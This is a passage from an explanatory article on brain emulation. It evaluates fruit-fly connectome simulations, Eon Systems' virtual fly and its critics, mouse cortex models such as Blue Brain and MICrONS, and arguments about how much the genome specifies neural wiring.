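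Newer maps include the nerve cord. BANC, a map of a female, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, which came out that September, covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a single male. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, who helped make BANC, described the earlier connectomes as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*.

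Like the worm's connectome, these maps omit the strength and speed of synapses, the cells' ion channels and all extrasynaptic signals. FlyWire's images don't show gap junctions either. Each map also records one dead fly at one moment, so it doesn't show how hunger or tiredness would change the circuits.

Modellers again have to infer from transmitters whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners. For the fly, a machine-learning program predicts each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and it can be wrong about important cells. For example, the APL neuron inhibits the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre, and keeps its activity sparse. But in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) found that the program had labelled APL as excitatory in the BANC map.

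### The same equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire's map into a working simulation while adding very little to it. They took the 127,400 neurons in an early version of the map and treated every one as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with identical properties. Two equations describe each neuron:

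20 × dv/dt = s − (v + 52)

5 × ds/dt = −s

Here v is the neuron's voltage and s is its synaptic input, both in millivolts, and time is in milliseconds. With no input, the voltage settles at −52. An input of s pulls it towards −52 + s with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, while the input itself fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45, the neuron spikes, and v returns to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

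When a neuron spikes, the s of every neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

w = ± 0.275 × (number of synapses)

The sign is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. When A spikes, B's input jumps to 27.5 millivolts. B's voltage starts to climb towards −24.5 millivolts, but the input fades before it gets far. The voltage peaks at about −47.7 millivolts some nine milliseconds after the input arrives, so B does not fire. If A spikes again 10 milliseconds after the first spike, the second input adds to what remains of the first, and B fires. If the gap is 20 milliseconds, too much has leaked away, and B only reaches about −45.5 millivolts. A would need about 162 synapses to make B fire from rest with a single spike.

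Shiu and colleagues took most of these numbers from earlier measurements and models of fly neurons. They fitted only the 0.275, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make the motor neuron for one feeding muscle fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. If the crab's pyloric rhythm is any guide, a model that ignores all differences between neurons' intrinsic properties should do badly.

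### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues' model of the whole fruit fly brain, built from its wiring, reproduced part of the fly's feeding response. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, MN9 fired too. They then shuffled the connection weights at random, and MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions. So the response depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on a large network with roughly the right mix of strong and weak connections.

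Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. To test the model more broadly, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. It lifted for 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would lift it, and for 4 of the 95 that the model had predicted would not.

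Some successful predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to silence it when the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, activating them made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis in response to weak sugar but did not stop them responding to strong sugar.

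A grooming circuit provided another good test. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, which helps trigger antennal grooming. One group makes 103 synapses onto it and the other 78, so someone reading the wiring diagram would probably expect both to activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Nobody has yet silenced those three neurons in a fly to check this explanation.

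The failures mostly involved things the model leaves out. Its neurons never fire unless something activates them, so inhibiting one that is already silent has no effect. In flies, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, possibly because it suppresses another inhibitory neuron that was holding the feeding circuit back. The model can't reproduce this because its second inhibitory neuron is already silent. The model also failed to predict the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene in Usnea that neurons need to process peptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea works partly by releasing peptides, which the model doesn't include.

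### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. The predictions were all about feeding or antennal grooming, such as whether a particular neuron responds to sugar, or whether silencing one weakens the feeding response. People often mistake the 91% figure for a measure of how accurately a virtual fly behaves. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), for example, gives it as the "behavior accuracy" of a simulated fly that walks and grooms, although none of the predictions concerned walking.

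Most of the 164 predictions came from the test of 106 cell types, and the model was right about 101 of these types, or 95%. This is probably where Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* got its claim that the model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so a program that always predicted no movement would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are much better evidence that it works, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Without this test, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%.

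The model was still 88% accurate when the researchers raised the fitted constant by 30%, and 85% accurate when they lowered it by 30%, as long as they adjusted the strength of the sensory input to compensate. The results depended more on which connections they assumed were excitatory or inhibitory. Glutamate can excite or inhibit fly neurons, and the researchers assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

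This result looks far better than that of the worm model that did worse than guessing the average, but the tests were different. The worm researchers scored the size of each response between thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly checked whether there was any response, and they warn that their model's firing rates are probably wrong. They also chose circuits with well-known sensory inputs and a clear output. The results show that wiring and predicted transmitters are often enough to identify which neurons take part in a simple reflex. They provide much less evidence about circuits that depend on ongoing activity, precise timing or neuromodulators.

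### Training the unknown parameters

Another approach is to find the values missing from the connectome by training a model on a task. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of tens of thousands of neurons, covering 64 cell types from the fly's visual system and connected as in the connectome. They let neurons have different properties, and adjusted the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion in videos. They reasoned that the real circuit evolved partly to detect motion, so values that make the wiring good at this task may resemble the fly's own.

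Because the training had rewarded only the network's final answer, the useful test was to compare its individual neurons with their counterparts in flies. They often behaved alike, and the predictions matched recordings from many earlier experiments. One drawback of this approach is the number of free parameters. Shiu and colleagues mention a task-trained model with 734, while their own model has one. The approach also requires the modeller to know what the circuit is for. Motion detection is a reasonable guess for part of the visual system, but researchers have no equally clear task for much of the rest of the brain.

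Members of the same team have since extended the approach to movement. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, Mason McGill of Janelia presented a virtual fly whose body connects to a map of the nerve cord. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that the team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When the researchers cued the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the cord developed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forwards made it turn.

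Researchers can also learn about walking by simulating the cord's wiring alone, without a trained body. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated nerve cord connectomes and activated the command neurons one type at a time. DNg100, already known as a command neuron for walking, drove rhythmic leg activity most strongly. By removing neurons from the simulation, the researchers reduced the rhythm generator to three neurons, one inhibitory and two excitatory. Experimenters can test this proposed circuit by silencing those cells.

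### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The video also shows lights flickering across a picture of a fly's brain beside the virtual fly. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts.

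Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest description. The company, where Shiu is head of engineering, had joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the two exchanged signals. The connectome supplied only the middle of the process:

| Step | What carries it out | Does it come from the connectome? |
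|---|---|---|
| The fly touches sugar or gathers dust | Rules that make selected sensory neurons fire | No |
| Signals travel through the brain | Shiu's model | Yes |
| Brain activity becomes a command | A hand-chosen conversion from a few neurons | No |
| The legs carry out the command | Controllers trained to imitate real flies | No |

More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, and Eon used only a handful. Activity in one type set the walking speed, two types controlled steering, another started grooming, and MN9 started feeding. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict the car's path without simulating its engine. Eon's simulation left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of the engine. The company also added Lappalainen's visual model, but calls its activity "decorative" because it had little effect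 on what the fly did.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model could have been replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would have looked much the same, because the body could already do all three. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's controllers turn even a badly timed signal from the brain model into a well-formed step, so a viewer can't see the mistake.

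These criticisms seem right, and Eon concedes much of this in its own account, which states that the work does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that there are different levels of uploading. By that standard, though, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body.

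The brain model doesn't clearly meet even Zanichelli and colleagues' conditions for a minimal brain emulation. It seems to meet most of them, but one is a diversity of cell types, and the neurons in Shiu's model differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Joining the model to a body did not change this.

Outsiders have struggled to check how much the brain model contributed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released the code for the brain but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. Public accounts also differ on how Eon joined the parts. The Transmitter reports that it used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation.

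### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill, of the University of Washington, had already started building a demonstration of how such models can go wrong. Their group connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly. Signals from the fly's body entered the worm's connectome, and an artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. They trained the artificial network by deep reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to increase a score, in this case for walking.

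The simulated fly learned to walk realistically with a worm's wiring, which could not have evolved to coordinate six legs because worms have none. Brunton's group called the result a "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with parts from different animals.

The sphinx walks because the converter is so flexible. If the signals it receives change in some repeatable way as the body moves, training can find weights that turn them into steps, even if the brain doesn't encode how to walk. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even about 300 neurons provide enough variety for this. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia suspected that a random network connected to Eon's virtual body might also produce a walking fly.

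A virtual fly can behave in lifelike ways without a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Vaxenburg and colleagues that used a fairly simple controller and learned to fly, including making rapid turns, from the paths of real flies. Before anyone attached a brain map to NeuroMechFly, its developers had shown it navigating in much the same way as Eon's virtual fly.

The sphinx experiment shows that realistic walking can't distinguish a faithful brain model from an unfaithful one when training or a ready-made controller can supply the walking. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model contributed nothing. If Eon's account is correct, its fly had no trained converter between brain and body, and the brain model did determine when it groomed or fed. Behavior is also poor evidence of a faithful brain model in the demonstrations that hobbyists made after the male connectome came out.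 One virtual fly appeared to play the video game Beat Saber but made little use of what it saw. According to Mineault, its developer said that it had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others.

### Tests that a wrong model would fail

A better test of a brain model must be one that an unfaithful model would probably fail. The simplest test replaces the fly's wiring and keeps everything else the same. If a model with a shuffled connectome, or a worm's, performs as well after the same amount of training, the fly's wiring was not responsible for the behaviour.

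Minnick and colleagues ran such a test by giving Shiu's equation and parameter values to the 172,433 cells in the BANC map, which includes the nerve cord. They put the result in NeuroMechFly's body without training the network. Fixed rules turned smells into sensory activity and the activity of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty virtual flies searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, with walls in the way. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring, but 18% when each neuron kept its number of connections and had its partners shuffled. When the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the original leg commands, the flies reached 2%.

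This is much better evidence than Eon's video that the wiring matters to a virtual fly's behaviour. But even this model steered incorrectly, although it found the food. A real fly turns towards the side on which a neuron called DNa02 is active, whereas the virtual one turned away from it. Only an experiment on that individual neuron revealed the error, so finding the food did not show that the model steers as a fly does.

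Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed outright. One failure involved the escape reflex, in which two large neurons called giant fibres make the fly jump. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses from the giant fibres to the motor neurons for jumping, and the signal did not get through in the simulation. In living flies, gap junctions help to carry it. The pathway worked when the researchers added artificial connections in place of the missing junctions.

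The model simulated the sense of smell incorrectly, which no video would have revealed. In a living fly, an odour activates about 5% to 10% of the mushroom body's main neurons, which helps the fly tell odours apart. In the model, an odour activated 68% of them, different odours activated nearly the same cells, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The researchers could bring the percentage into the normal range by cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the synapse counts implied. They knew to do this only because other people had recorded from real flies, and without such recordings a modeller would have no way to notice the error.

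The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants researchers to judge an emulation by its internal activity rather than by whether it completes a task. For example, a virtual fly should have a working compass bump, and its neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, even when it is idle. This standard is demanding because nobody can record every spike in a fly's brain, but researchers can compare samples of neurons. They can also silence or activate neurons that the modellers did not use for fitting, and check whether the model predicted the size of each effect as well as its direction. For yes-or-no predictions, they should report how well a simple guess would do.

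A copy of a particular fly should also share that fly's memories. To test this, experimenters could teach a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and see whether a model built from the map avoids the same smell. Shiu's model could pass only if learning had changed the number of synapses or which neurons they connect, because it assumes that all synapses are equally strong.

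## The mouse cortex

The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It handles much of perception and planned movement, and in a mouse it contains about 10 million neurons in six layers. Most are pyramidal neurons, which excite other cells and receive thousands of synapses on their branches.

Nobody has a wiring diagram of a mouse's whole cortex, or even of one complete area of it. Findings also transfer less easily from one mouse to another than from one fly to another. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fly cell type is often just a few neurons that do the same job in every fly, whereas a mammalian type includes a huge number of cells that respond to different things.

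Researchers have nevertheless modelled pieces of cortex in different ways. Some built them from detailed model cells, some mapped a block of tissue after recording its activity, and some trained an artificial network to predict how cortical neurons respond.

### Building cortex from detailed cells

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate brain tissue from the cells up. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The modelled tissue was from an area that handles touch on the hind limb in two-week-old rats, rather than mice.

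The researchers recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were clear enough to classify by shape, and 1,009 were good enough to trace in three dimensions. They identified 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and firing pattern together. To fill the volume, they made copies of the traced cells with slightly altered branches.

Each model cell consists of hundreds of short segments. A segment has its own voltage and follows an equation like the crab neuron's, with extra terms for current from its neighbours. For the fifth segment of an unbranched stretch, the equation is

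C × dV₅/dt = (V₄ − V₅)/R + (V₆ − V₅)/R − (channel and synaptic currents in segment 5)

where R is the resistance between adjoining segments. An input far out on a branch fades as it travels towards the cell body, and inputs that arrive close together can affect each other on the way.

The wiring was the weakest part. Experimenters had studied only some of the 3,025 possible pairings of the 55 cell types, so Markram and colleagues filled in the connections by rule. Axons came close enough to dendrites to form a synapse at about 638 million contacts. Keeping them all would have connected far too many neighbouring cells, so a program deleted contacts at random, then removed connections with too few contacts, and finally removed more connections at random until their frequency and the spacing of synapses were realistic. About 36.7 million synapses remained, or one contact in 17. The rule used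 the cells' types, shapes and positions, but not what they respond to.

The simulated tissue reproduced the results of a range of experiments on slices and living animals, though the researchers had not adjusted its parameters to match them. Its neurons could also switch sharply between firing together and firing more independently. These results are better evidence than a fitted model could give, but they concern general patterns of activity. The model had no task to perform, and many different wirings might produce the same patterns.

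### What would have counted as success

In a 2009 lecture, Markram had promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, which is far more than a small piece of rat cortex. Later that year an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation of a cat's brain, and Markram complained to IBM that the simulation was a "scam" because its neurons were much simpler than real ones.

Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who later worked on mapping the mouse cortex, thought that Markram's accusation cast doubt on Blue Brain too. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book, he argued that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for judging its progress. He praised its model cells but not its wiring, which followed Peters' rule. Under this rule, synapses form at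 random wherever axons and dendrites touch, but biologists had already found exceptions.

Markram and colleagues partly addressed the complaint about criteria by comparing their 2015 model with experiments they had not used to build it. But passing such tests doesn't show how far a model is from being a faithful copy, especially when the modellers choose the tests.

By then Markram's larger venture, the Human Brain Project, was in trouble. It had begun in 2013 with a promised €1 billion and the aim of developing tools for understanding the brain and its diseases. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission criticising the project's management and narrow approach, and Markram lost his leading role the following year. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project eventually received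 €607 million. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

The Human Brain Project left behind EBRAINS, a collection of brain atlases, data and modelling tools for other researchers. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* publicises outside reviewers' conclusion that the project significantly advanced neuroscience. That can be true even though the project never produced what Markram promised in 2009.

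Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that this meant it had overcome most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. Seung's objection applies here too, because a team can finish the tools for building a model brain without showing that the model works like a mouse's brain.

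### Larger simulations

The project's researchers have since published a model about 140 times larger than the one from 2015. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of most of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. Once the researchers had fixed a value for cells or synapses, they did not change it to improve the activity of the whole network. They used noise in place of input from parts of the brain outside the model, and adjusted only the ten numbers that described this input.

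With these settings, the model reproduced results from five published experiments. Isbister and colleagues had used two of them for calibration, so only the other three are independent tests. The model also uses some measurements from mice and adult rats where data from young rats were missing.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations at this level of detail are often thousands of times slower than real time. He thought a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine.

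The Allen Institute called the simulation a "virtual copy" of the cortex, but Arkhipov said that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". It has no neuromodulators, its synapses don't change with experience, and its sensory input is crude. The work shows that computers can handle a model of this size and detail, but modellers still lack the measurements to fill it in correctly.

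### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that neuroscientists could not hope for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has produced what Bae and colleagues call a first draft of this.

The project used one male mouse. For about a week in 2018, he watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated scenes while walking on a treadmill with his head held still. Over 14 sessions, researchers recorded calcium signals from about 76,000 pyramidal neurons in the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, and in three higher visual areas.

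They then removed the tissue and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine around the clock so they could stop it before it lost several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices. Software identified more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. In samples that people had checked by hand, the software found 89% of the synapses, and 96% of those it reported were real.

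The software traces dendrites well but often loses the thinner axons. People and error-correcting programs had made more than a million corrections by September 2024, yet only 1,433 neurons had corrected axons, many of them still incomplete. Extending one axon can take anywhere from 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. (A map of the whole mouse brain would therefore be extremely expensive with these methods.)

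In the map, one corrected pyramidal neuron makes 1,412 synapses inside the block. Researchers could trace each of 1,053 of these to a single receiving cell, and they could match 365 of the 1,412 to neurons whose activity they had recorded. Before MICrONS, a similar study of mouse visual cortex had mapped connections among just 29 neurons with known responses.

Crick's request has been only partly met. The microscope didn't record the activity of inhibitory neurons, and calcium signals are too slow to show every spike. Many axons also enter the block from elsewhere, so the map doesn't show which cells they come from or what those cells were doing.

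### Which neurons connect

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the map to test whether neurons that respond alike tend to connect. They took 148 neurons with corrected axons and compared each one's responses to videos with those of other cells.

Each neuron resembled its synaptic partners more than it resembled its near misses, the cells whose dendrites came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon but formed no synapse with it. It resembled the near misses more than it resembled cells in the same region that its axon never approached. Axons therefore tend to run near similar cells and to form synapses with the more similar of those they pass. The pattern held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher areas, and for connections in both directions between them.

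Under a strict version of Peters' rule, connected cells should have been no more similar in what they respond to than cells that came close without connecting. Seung's suspicion about Blue Brain's wiring was correct in this respect. Two cells of the same type and in the same position are interchangeable under Blue Brain's rule, but in a mouse, a cell's partners depend partly on what the cell responds to.

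Ding and colleagues also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran near cells that were similar in either respect, but which of these neighbours they formed synapses with depended only on what the cells responded to.

These tendencies hold only on average and can't be used to work out the wiring. For example, similar neurons had larger synapses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size.

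To see what such connections might do, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. During training, the network developed more connections between similar units, and deleting these reduced its performance more than deleting random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that the mouse's connections help in the same way, but nobody has yet selectively removed them from a mouse.

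Inhibitory neurons are selective too. In *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that neurons of one common inhibitory type most strongly inhibit the pyramidal neurons that strongly excite them and respond to similar images as they do. Neuroscientists had often assumed that inhibitory neurons suppress all their neighbours alike.

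Isbister and colleagues tested how much such preferences matter by rewiring their rat model to follow rules other researchers had found for inhibitory neurons in the MICrONS map. Inhibitory cells then suppressed each other more and needed stronger input from outside the model to fire at realistic rates. Both the original and the new wiring could produce those rates with suitable input, so realistic firing rates don't show that a model's wiring is correct.

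### Predicting responses without the wiring

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity without using wiring data. The network receives the video the mouse is watching, the direction of its gaze, its running speed and the size of its pupils, which vary with alertness. A large shared part called the core converts these into 512 features at each place in the image. The model then predicts a neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the features at one place, with different weights for each neuron.

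The researchers trained the core on about 900 minutes of recordings from around 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to new animals, including the MICrONS mouse.

Each neuron's score was the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses to new videos, divided by the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. That limit is below 1 because a neuron responds differently each time the mouse sees the same video. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median score passed 0.65. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of data to do the same. Squaring 0.65 gives 0.42, so at that score the model explains roughly 42% of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

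Wang and colleagues also tested the model on images unlike any in its training, such as flashing dots, moving dots and drifting patches of stripes. With only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video, it scored above 0.55 on the stripes. It also estimated the angle of edge or stripe that each neuron responds to most. For the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, half of the estimates were within 4 degrees of the measured angle. A model that had only memorised how neurons respond to films would probably have failed these tests.

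Predicting responses this accurately doesn't explain how the cortex produces them. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B. In the model, A and B are separate readings of the same core, and no signal passes between them. Deleting A from the model wouldn't change the prediction for B, but silencing A in a mouse could change B's activity. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the model is a simulation, not an emulation.

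Researchers could try to work out the core's algorithm, but the mouse might use a different one. Many networks could convert the same videos into the same responses, just as many sets of conductances produce the crab's rhythm. Ding and colleagues write that they currently treat the model as a "black box".

The model is still a very useful black box. Ding and colleagues used it to separate what neurons respond to from where in the visual field they respond, and its estimates of similarity between neurons predicted connections better than the limited recordings did. The weights it learned for each neuron also contain some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues used these weights alone to assign neurons to 11 anatomical types with 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance.

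Researchers can also run far more tests on the model than on a mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes searching more than a million images per neuron for ones that excite or suppress it. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on predicted responses, so experimenters still need to show the chosen images to real animals.

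### How complicated one neuron is

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much simple models such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron leave out. They fed many random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed model of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well.

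Most of the difficulty came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. It opens in response to the neurotransmitter glutamate but passes little current unless the local voltage is already raised. Several inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the neuron.

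If living neurons work this way, a brain model made of simple threshold units leaves out a great deal of computation. A connectome would also have to record where each synapse sits on a dendrite, as electron microscope maps like MICrONS do.

But a neuron can be hard to imitate without performing an equally complicated computation for the brain. Copying the exact current through one of the 6502's transistors would also take an elaborate model, yet the chip's logic depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. The number of layers partly reflects what artificial networks can easily copy. The experiment also used a model neuron with random inputs, whereas a neuron in a working brain may receive a much narrower range of patterns.

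Some evidence supports using simpler model neurons. In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a model of about 230,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex in two versions, one with detailed branching cells and one with point neurons. The two versions had the same connections and produced similar distributions of firing rates. Seung wrote that a simple model in which a neuron adds up its inputs approximates many neurons well, though it fails badly for some.

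Neither side has settled the matter. Firing rates are an easy test to pass, as Isbister's rewired model showed, and two models with similar rates could differ in which neurons respond to a particular image. A stricter test would be to silence chosen cells or block NMDA receptors in a mouse and see whether the detailed model predicts the result better.

### What the cortex computes

Neuroscientists agree on much of what neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle in a particular part of the visual field, and neighbouring parts of the cortex generally respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Cells in higher areas tend to respond best to more complex features. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that these more complex responses come from combining the outputs of cells with simpler ones,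 and their proposal is still the standard starting point.

Even this description is incomplete. Ding and colleagues note that the images that best excite neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex can differ markedly from simple stripes. The features the predictive model learned also predicted connections better than the neurons' preferred angles did, but nobody has a short description of those features.

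Researchers agree much less about the purpose of these responses. One proposal is that the visual cortex learns to recognise objects, and another is that it constantly predicts its own input and passes on the errors. Wang and colleagues point out that artificial networks trained for either purpose often develop activity resembling the brain's. The resemblance therefore doesn't show which proposal is right, and both may be partly right or wrong.

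It is also unclear how far any answer would extend beyond vision. The areas of cortex that handle touch, sound and movement have a similar layered structure, so some neuroscientists suspect that the whole cortex performs one basic computation. Nobody has identified such a computation, and the areas also differ in their cells and connections. The recordings used for Wang's model came from mice that were watching videos and had no decisions to make. Mice also use their visual cortex when they hunt for food or avoid predators, and those recordings could not show what it does then.

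## How brains learn

Much of what a mouse's cortex does depends on what that mouse has learned. Someone who wanted to replicate a brain might therefore ignore its finished wiring, copy its starting structure and its rules for learning, and let the copy learn the rest from experience. AI developers already work this way. They write code that trains an artificial network, and the training sets the strengths of the network's connections, called weights.

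### A short recipe with a complicated result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the best-known argument for this approach in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture (which units connect to which), an objective (a score for how wrong the network's answers are) and a learning rule (how each weight changes to improve the score). Anyone can read the trained network's millions of weights, but in 2019 nobody could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers have since recovered parts of the algorithms inside some trained networks.

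Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short description of the trained network exists. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that recognises objects has to be complicated because the world is complicated. Adults know that clowns carry balloons and that the balloons in one famous song are red, facts that nobody could work out from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

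The brain's recipe is short partly because it leaves out the data the brain learns from. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an explanation of vision would have to include all the photographs in ImageNet, a standard training set. Someone building a brain from its recipe would likewise have to provide a body and years of experience. The result would be a new individual without anyone else's memories.

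Developers usually start artificial networks with random weights, but a newborn animal's brain already has a great deal of structure. Any attempt to replicate how brains learn therefore has to include whatever the genome contributes.

### What the genome can specify

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, makes the calculation. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Picking out one of them takes about 37 yes-or-no choices, or bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. If each neuron makes 1,000 synapses, there are 10¹⁴ synapses, and a list of their targets needs

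37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. (Zador puts the gap at a factor of a million or more, slightly above what his own figures give.)

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. A table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs 302², or about 91,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

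Learning need not supply everything missing from the human genome, because a short rule can specify many connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calculated how much information it takes to list arbitrary connections, but nobody knows how much of the brain's wiring is arbitrary in this sense. He thinks that animals rely heavily on wiring rules that evolution has built into the genome. Spiders hunt without being taught, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Even learning often fills in an innate framework. Young rats, for example, form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, although the details of each map depend on the place.

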